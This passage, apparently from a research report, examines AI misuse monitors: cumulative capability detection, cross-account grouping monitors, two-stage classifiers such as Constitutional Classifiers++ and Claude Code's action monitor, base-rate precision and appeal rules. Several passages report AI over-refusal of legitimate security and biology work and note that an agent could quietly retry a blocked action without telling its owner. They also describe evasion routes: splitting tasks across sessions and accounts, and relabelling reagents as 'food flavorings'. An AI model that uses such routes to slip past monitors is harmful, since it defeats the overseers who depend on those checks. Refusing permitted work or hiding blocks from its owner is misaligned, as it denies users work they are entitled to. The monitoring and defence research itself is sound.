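2. For each session, a language model reads what the agent produced, but not what the user asked for. It answers yes or no for every capability on the list, which gives a row of ones and zeros called a binary vector.
3. Magnet combines the new vector with the user's earlier ones. A capability counts as present if any session has produced it.
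4. Magnet flags the user when the combined vector contains a chosen fraction of the capabilities for any one attack.

If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors for a user's sessions, the combined vector is:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Suppose an attack requires components A, B, C and D, and the operator wants to flag any user who has accumulated three of the four. One user's record might develop as follows.

| Session | Produced | Session vector | Combined vector | Components held |
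|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1000 | 1000 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 0000 | 1000 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | A again, and C | 1010 | 1010 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | D | 0001 | 1011 | 3 of 4, flag |

No session produced more than two components, so applying the same threshold to each session alone would have flagged none of them. Neither the second A nor the empty session changed the total. A reviewer can also check the reason for the flag, which is that the user holds A, C and D.

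### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors that used the same expert list and model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The per-session detector evaluated each session separately. The compression detector, which resembles the buffer, selected the 20 messages from a user's whole history that were closest in meaning to the listed attacks and evaluated them together.

The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 benign cases. The counts in the table and Magnet's precision follow from those percentages.

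| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

The compression detector caught 46 more attacks than the per-session detector, so having some memory of earlier sessions made a large difference. Magnet caught only five more than the compression detector, which is too few to show that its kind of memory is better.

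A second experiment suggests how much these results can vary. On a sample of 100 attacks, the compression detector's recall was 59 percent and Magnet's was 73 percent, a much wider gap than in the main test. The researchers then filled the histories with copies of one session's messages. With 25 copies, recall was 43 percent for compression and 66 percent for Magnet. But with 5 to 15 copies, the compression detector did about as well as Magnet or better. According to the paper's introduction, harmless sessions weakened the compression detector, but no detector's F1 changed much in the experiment that added them.

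The benign cases were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack runs. They were fairly easy because few involved people who might need several of the components for honest work. The test also covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used one account and didn't try to avoid Magnet.

### Whether capability is better evidence than intent

Isak and Dressman argue that what a user has obtained is harder to disguise than what the user claims to want. Anyone can call a request a class project, but an attacker can disguise the product only so far because it still has to work.

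The test can't compare stated intent with capability as evidence, because none of the three detectors judged stated intent alone. The labels also favour capability. An attack run counted as successful only if it produced at least half of the required pieces, and failed runs went into the benign group. A detector that correctly flagged a failed phishing attempt would therefore have been marked as raising a false alarm.

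Evidence from real cases is mixed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Iran who was building spyware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent once the operator split the work into smaller sessions of ordinary-looking web development. A monitor like Magnet could have done well here because the results included fake login pages, which are much more revealing than a request for help with a web page.

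In another of Anthropic's cases, a monitor that ignored stated intent would have discarded the clearest evidence of wrongdoing. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents, probably for the Russian government and defence firms. These requests and Claude's outputs were all mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls.

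Sometimes neither kind of evidence is visible in the sessions. Anthropic found a company that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps whose users believed they were talking to people. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the output was conversation. The apps deceived users through the way they presented the personas and charged for messages, and no single exchange revealed this.

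### Components with honest uses

A company training its staff to spot phishing may need a phishing email, a copy of a login page and somewhere to host it, just as an attacker would. Combining each user's requests across sessions shows that both could carry out the attack, but only the company has permission to do so.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions that their test attacks needed. When attackers used accounts that the service couldn't link, even a filter given the exact function each request would supply either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

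Magnet partly avoids this problem by looking for combinations, which are rarer than single components. But the combined vector never loses a component, so an innocent user's record can move closer to a flag but never further away. Suppose each of a web developer's sessions has a 1 percent chance of producing each of A, B, C and D, independently of the others. After 20 sessions, the developer has about a 2 percent chance of having produced at least three of the four. After 200 sessions, the chance is 91 percent. The example is invented, and an attack with rarer components would cause fewer false alarms. Letting old components expire would also help, but a patient attacker could then space out sessions so that earlier components expire.

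Anthropic found a similar limit in biology. Two researchers used Claude to design new toxins that could have led to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed the work because the company had designed it to restrict information about known biological weapons. The company concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, because classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent. It recommends offering the most advanced biology help only to users it has vetted. Vetting relies on evidence about who the user is, which can't be found in the requests or outputs.

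Isak and Dressman would keep intent as a separate signal that an operator can combine with the capability record. That seems sensible, because the record shows what a user could now do, and an operator needs other evidence to decide whether to stop them.

### When the expert list goes out of date

Magnet's list is harder to evade than a list of banned words because it names what an output does. A seller can get past a word list with a new nickname, but Magnet's list still covers component B if someone renames it. However, an attacker can escape detection by finding a substitute for B, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the method detects only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance.

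Attackers' methods also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers' use of AI to find valid accounts inside a system they had already entered had risen by 8.9 percent, while AI-assisted phishing had fallen by 8.6 percent. It also reported that the number of techniques an attacker uses and the choice of tools had become weaker signs of how dangerous the attacker is, because AI can carry out advanced steps for people who lack the skill. This finding doesn't refute Magnet, which counts components of one attack rather than an attacker's techniques in general. But it suggests that a threshold such as three out of four could need revision even if the list of components stays accurate.

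Adding a component E to the list creates another difficulty, because the operator can find out which users already have E only by rereading old sessions. An operator that kept the vectors but deleted the conversations would have to start every user at zero for E.

### One account is not one person

A record for each account works best when people and accounts match one to one. The operator in Iran had free accounts under 16 separate organisations. If the components came from different accounts, each of the 16 records might have stayed below the threshold. Isak and Dressman cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in which attackers spread their work over several accounts, sessions or models. They suggest linking activity by payment method, device or internet address, which are harder to change than a user name.

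Tracking can also produce the opposite error, combining several people's activity into one user's record. Anthropic found that one account asking for help with a grant application on poxviruses was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Adding up the account's output could have shown a combination that no single customer had. In another case, a hacker used stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude) for a month, mixing the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A record attached to such a key would have attributed the hacker's components to the owner.

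*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on buffers, describes a monitor designed to catch attacks without information about who owns which account. The monitor scores each request, then groups it with similar requests from any account. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99 percent of requests needed no such review and had almost no extra delay.

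The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises spread over many sessions and hidden among harmless ones. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |
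| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

Grouping helped at both ratios, but Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and harmful conversations on a real service are probably much rarer than one in 100. An early version also kept ambiguous requests in its groups for too long, which caused many false alarms. Magnet's permanent record has the same weakness, but with grouping, one user's ambiguous request can also count against another user.

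### What Anthropic does about accounts

Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. When its investigators identify an operation, they look for other accounts behind it, using signs such as shared network infrastructure and similar behaviour. In the weapons cases, the company says it banned every account it could link to the people involved. It also watches for new accounts from the same people, uses the findings to improve its automated detection and shares information with other companies and governments.

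Linking a group's accounts can matter because most of them may look innocent. The company connected nine accounts to a group developing software for a swarm of attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Reviewing those eight separately would probably have revealed nothing about the drones.

Bans don't always keep users out. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't offered. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

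The report is good evidence that account-level investigation can uncover operations that aren't visible in single sessions, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. It also gives no estimate of how many operations Anthropic missed or how many innocent accounts it banned.

### The privacy cost

To track a user across sessions, a company has to keep some record of those sessions. Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the company doesn't store their conversations. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic argues that providing advanced biology help safely will require data retention and information about users' accounts and institutions.

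Most people in such records will have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It had to examine all of them to find the few that raised concerns. The company didn't name the researchers in its published biology cases because it didn't claim they intended harm, and naming them could have put them at risk.

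Stored records can also reach people other than the company's investigators, including governments. Anthropic publishes reports twice a year on government requests for user data. Keeping fewer conversations leaves a company with less to hand over.

Magnet could reduce the amount of stored text, because its running record is only a row of ones and zeros, but the model still has to read every session to produce it. The row is itself sensitive, since it may record a named customer as holding three of the four parts of an attack. If the company has deleted the conversations, the customer can't easily show that a part came from a chemistry lesson or that the model misread it.

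Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that companies may want stronger identity or payment checks, so that an attacker can't simply open another account. These checks would require every honest user to give up more personal information, and determined criminals may still get through. Anthropic describes one who used automated tools to pass identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later.

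Even a complete record at one company can miss work done elsewhere. The virologists' platform sent a competitor's model questions that Claude would refuse, and the dating company used models from several providers for different jobs. Companies already share findings about operations they have identified, but to detect an unidentified operation whose components are spread across providers, they would also have to share records about ordinary users.

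## False positives, rare harm and legitimate uses

Most of the activity a monitor checks is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. Some of the people wrongly flagged are security staff, biologists and shopkeepers whose ordinary work resembles the harmful activity the monitor is meant to detect.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose an operator monitors a million agent runs, of which 1,000 are harmful. With the 94.3 percent recall that Pramod and colleagues measured for action framing on split tasks, and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the monitor would flag 943 harmful runs and 99,900 harmless ones. About 0.9 percent of the flagged runs would be harmful. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 8,400 hours.

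The general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. With the same million runs and recall, a lower false-positive rate would change the result as follows.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 943 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 943 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 943 | 999 | 49% |
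| 0.01% | 943 | 100 | 90% |

When harm is rare and the false-positive rate equals the base rate times recall, about half the flags are correct. The lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold would normally also miss more harmful runs.

Test sets rarely show how low a detector's precision falls when harm is rare, because they contain so much harm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87 percent of the test runs were failures, and precision was 97 to 99 percent. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, the same detector would have a precision of 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent did.

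Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. One simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs and 39 percent of harmless runs that resembled attacks. With attacks making up 2 percent of runs, its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they all resembled attacks. Most of a security company's daily traffic may be harmless runs that resemble attacks.

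AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, asks a language model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. On one benchmark, its AUC was 0.93 with either Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the monitor's own rule for raising a flag, precision at a 2 percent attack rate would be 10 percent with Llama and 32 percent with Claude, because Claude wrongly flagged far fewer runs. On a second benchmark, precision with Claude would be only 5 percent.

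### Adding a second check

An operator can send flagged runs to a stricter check and act only if both checks agree. Suppose the second check, used alone on all traffic, would catch 90 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. The benefit of adding it depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
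|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First check alone | 943 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Both checks, unrelated errors | 849 | 999 | 46% |
| Both checks, false alarms overlap completely | 849 | 9,990 | 7.8% |

If the errors are unrelated, the second check wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless runs it receives, or 999. In the last row, the first check also flags every harmless run that the second would wrongly flag, so all 9,990 of the second check's false alarms remain. Real checks probably fall between these cases. For example, a phishing email written for staff training could easily trigger both checks.

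The second check also discards some correct flags, which lowers recall from 94 to 85 percent. Recall falls less if the two checks miss the same harmful runs. If the second check missed all the harmful runs that the first had missed, the two together would still catch 90 percent.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has tested a two-stage design on real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

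It also judged requests and replies separately, which left it open to neutral labels. Testers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", for example, so its reply looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that reads the two together:

1. While the guarded model writes a reply, a linear probe reads its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each step. The probe calculates a weighted sum of these numbers as a score for harm, and averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word won't trigger it.
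2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. It reads the request and the reply.
3. The system combines both scores to make the final decision, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

The probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed. This matters because the first stage runs on all traffic. In an earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of a probe, the first stage accounted for about 77 percent of the compute.

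The next table compares the designs. Testers tried to break each one, and a method counted as a serious weakness if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
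| Two stages, starting with a small model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of compute, and Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1 percent. The evidence on weaknesses is less clear, because the last three designs had one to five each and the testers' questions and incentives changed between rounds. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87 percent from the first version's rate of 0.38 percent, but two of the intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

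Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored exchanges but did not act on the scores. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 (5.5 percent), and the full system would have refused 500 (0.05 percent).

The 0.05 percent figure limits how many harmless users the system could have refused, but it doesn't give the system's precision, because the paper doesn't report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful. The figure also limits recall. If 1,000 in a million exchanges had been harmful, a system that refused 500 would have missed at least half. Attempts to get help with such weapons are probably much rarer than that, so recall could still be high.

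Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) than two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone. These results concern missed attacks, so the two might still raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and its score counts for more than half of the final decision.

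### Two checks on an agent's actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor for a coding agent's actions. Before the agent runs a risky command, a model quickly decides whether to block it, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, the same model reasons through the same information before deciding again. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision.

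On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent and the full system 0.4 percent. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system 17 percent. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, these rates imply that about 1 percent of the actions blocked by the first stage would be harmful, compared with about 17 percent for the full system. The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms using the same model and the same evidence, so more careful reasoning can help even without new information.

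Even a low false positive rate per action can make a wrong block likely over a whole run. If an agent takes 200 checked actions and each has an independent 0.4 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block is 55 percent. Anthropic reduces the disruption from these mistakes by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try a safer method. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

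Human review may be a weak second check, because people who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading them. In a coding study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands, and each saw one clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the automated monitor. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because the code wasn't their own. Still, reviewers who received over 100 wrong flags for each correct one, as in the first calculation, might do little better.

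### Harmless requests with alarming words

Language models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often this happens. These benchmarks usually test a model's own refusals, so they provide only indirect evidence about separate monitors.

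*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared a model's refusals across four groups of existing prompts. The model refused 59 percent of alarming-sounding but harmless prompts from XSTest and 8 percent of plain harmless ones. It also refused all the harmful prompts that contained no trigger words, so it wasn't merely matching words. The alarming words mainly increased refusals of harmless requests.

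Training can create this kind of error. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with five words, including "drug", "kill" and "shoot". The researchers trained versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, each time adding an explicit refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained one chosen word. Each version became more likely to refuse harmless questions containing that word, while its answers to other questions hardly changed.

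The best evidence from real work concerns computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help with 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 30.5 percent for requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent for the rest. It was 43.8 percent for requests about system hardening, which means making a computer harder to break into.

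Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning apart from the terms. However, the overall rate implies that only about 5 percent of the requests contained the terms, so the groups can't be matched pairs, and some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. Campbell and colleagues also found that the presence of these terms and of claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly (AUC 0.57), while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well (0.83). A model may therefore react to a request's general similarity to an attack, and replacing one alarming word might not be enough to avoid a refusal.

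### People flagged for their apparent purpose

A monitor that judges purpose should classify the Python question correctly. It is more likely to misjudge people who do the same things as criminals for good reasons. Penetration testers, for example, break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic explains that the testers' work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation, neither of which is visible in the commands.

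Telling the model that the work is authorised may not help. In the competition data, models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or having permission, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. They suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. They also report a 50 percent refusal rate for requests that contained both a claim of authorisation and an alarming term, but judging by their other figures, there were only about ten such requests.

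Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block to catch more harmful ones. In security, this margin covers a large fraction of low-risk work. The classifiers are also meant to block penetration testing until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access. Anthropic now offers approved security users wider access, but warns that the system may still block work they are allowed to do. In *The safety penalty*, published by the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictions like these hamper the response to attacks in progress.

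According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests. People asking about lab results or studying biology benefited most. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The 85 percent figure measures how much less often the classifier intervenes, not what share of harmless questions it still blocks.

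Monitors may also wrongly flag people who use drugs and those who try to keep them safe. Someone who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together may be trying to prevent an overdose. A classifier that detects references to drugs would flag the question by design. A monitor that classifies by purpose might pass it, but a dealer could ask the same question. There appear to be no published false-positive rates for either kind of monitor on harm-reduction conversations.

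Research doesn't cover lawful sellers much better. The ivory searches on eBay showed that a word list can match mostly innocent adverts, but nobody seems to have measured error rates for monitors that judge how a seller behaves.

Most measured error rates for monitors that judge actions come from coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor approved 99.1 percent of a sample of actions that employees had approved themselves. This implies a false-positive rate of about 0.9 percent if the employees were right. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests, often apparently by habit, so a user's approval is weak evidence that an action is harmless. Neither figure is strong evidence about error rates on a marketplace.

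### The case for word rules

Given these errors, a platform might reasonably prefer a fixed list of banned words. Checking an advert against a list takes almost no computation, while even the lightweight probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ needs access to the guarded model's internals, which a marketplace for other companies' agents wouldn't have. Sellers can read the list before writing an advert, and the same wording always gets the same result. A word filter can also block an advert before anyone sees it.

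Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the loss of predictability and don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. Their monitor can consider context, but testers found ways to mislead it.

A check that takes little compute can still create a lot of work if people have to deal with its mistakes. *StepShield* (2026) compared a guard that matched fixed patterns with a language model judging the same agent runs. The pattern guard caught 86 percent of the harmful runs but flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones, while the model caught 95 percent and flagged 5.6 percent. In the test, where 8.1 percent of runs were harmful, 9 percent of the pattern guard's flags were correct, compared with 60 percent of the model's. The model's advantage would be of limited use if harm were much rarer, since under 2 percent of its flags would be correct at one harmful run in 1,000. A narrower list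 of patterns could raise fewer false alarms, though it would probably catch fewer harmful runs.

Fixed rules can also approve dangerous actions under a neutral label. To avoid repeated permission requests, many users of coding agents let their agent run any command that begins with "python". Python is a programming language, so such a command could do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger. Anthropic's auto mode suspends these rules so that its monitor can examine what the command would do.

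Many of the advantages of word rules come from being fixed, and rules about actions can be fixed too. Both companies use such rules to reduce their monitors' work. Claude Code always lets the agent read files and search text, because these tools can't change anything. OpenAI's agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The monitor examined the other 720 and rejected seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue. These rules are predictable, take little compute, and apply before the agent acts.

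This reply is less convincing for marketplaces, because a platform can't easily list the purchases that can't lead to harm, the way a software company can list the tools that can't change a file. The platform may have to choose between judging an advert immediately by its wording and waiting for evidence about the buyers.

### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Word rules make a decision easier to challenge. A seller who learns that a filter removed an advert because of the word "speed" can reply that the advert is for a bicycle. A notice that a pattern of activity suggests misuse is much harder to answer.

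The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons in either case. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must generally send the user a clear and specific statement. The statement must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
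- the facts behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the content allegedly broke, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

There is an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, so a spammer may get no explanation.

Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding and they can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

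A platform that judges behaviour can meet these requirements only if it keeps evidence it can explain. For a canister of nitrous oxide, it might cite the delivery addresses, the repeated night-time orders and the customer reviews that mention getting high. The seller could then dispute each fact, which would not be possible with only a suspicion score of 8 out of 10. The explanation could also help a dishonest seller avoid detection next time, as naming a banned word does.

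The act clearly applies when a marketplace removes a listing. It is less certain that it applies when an AI company blocks one of an agent's tool calls, because the company may not be restricting content it hosts for a user. An agent could also receive the explanation for a block and try another method without telling its owner, who then wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

Article 15 may eventually provide some of the missing error rates. It requires services, except those run by small companies, to publish regular moderation reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated systems they use. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for these figures because a seller who loses a cheap advert may write another instead of appealing.
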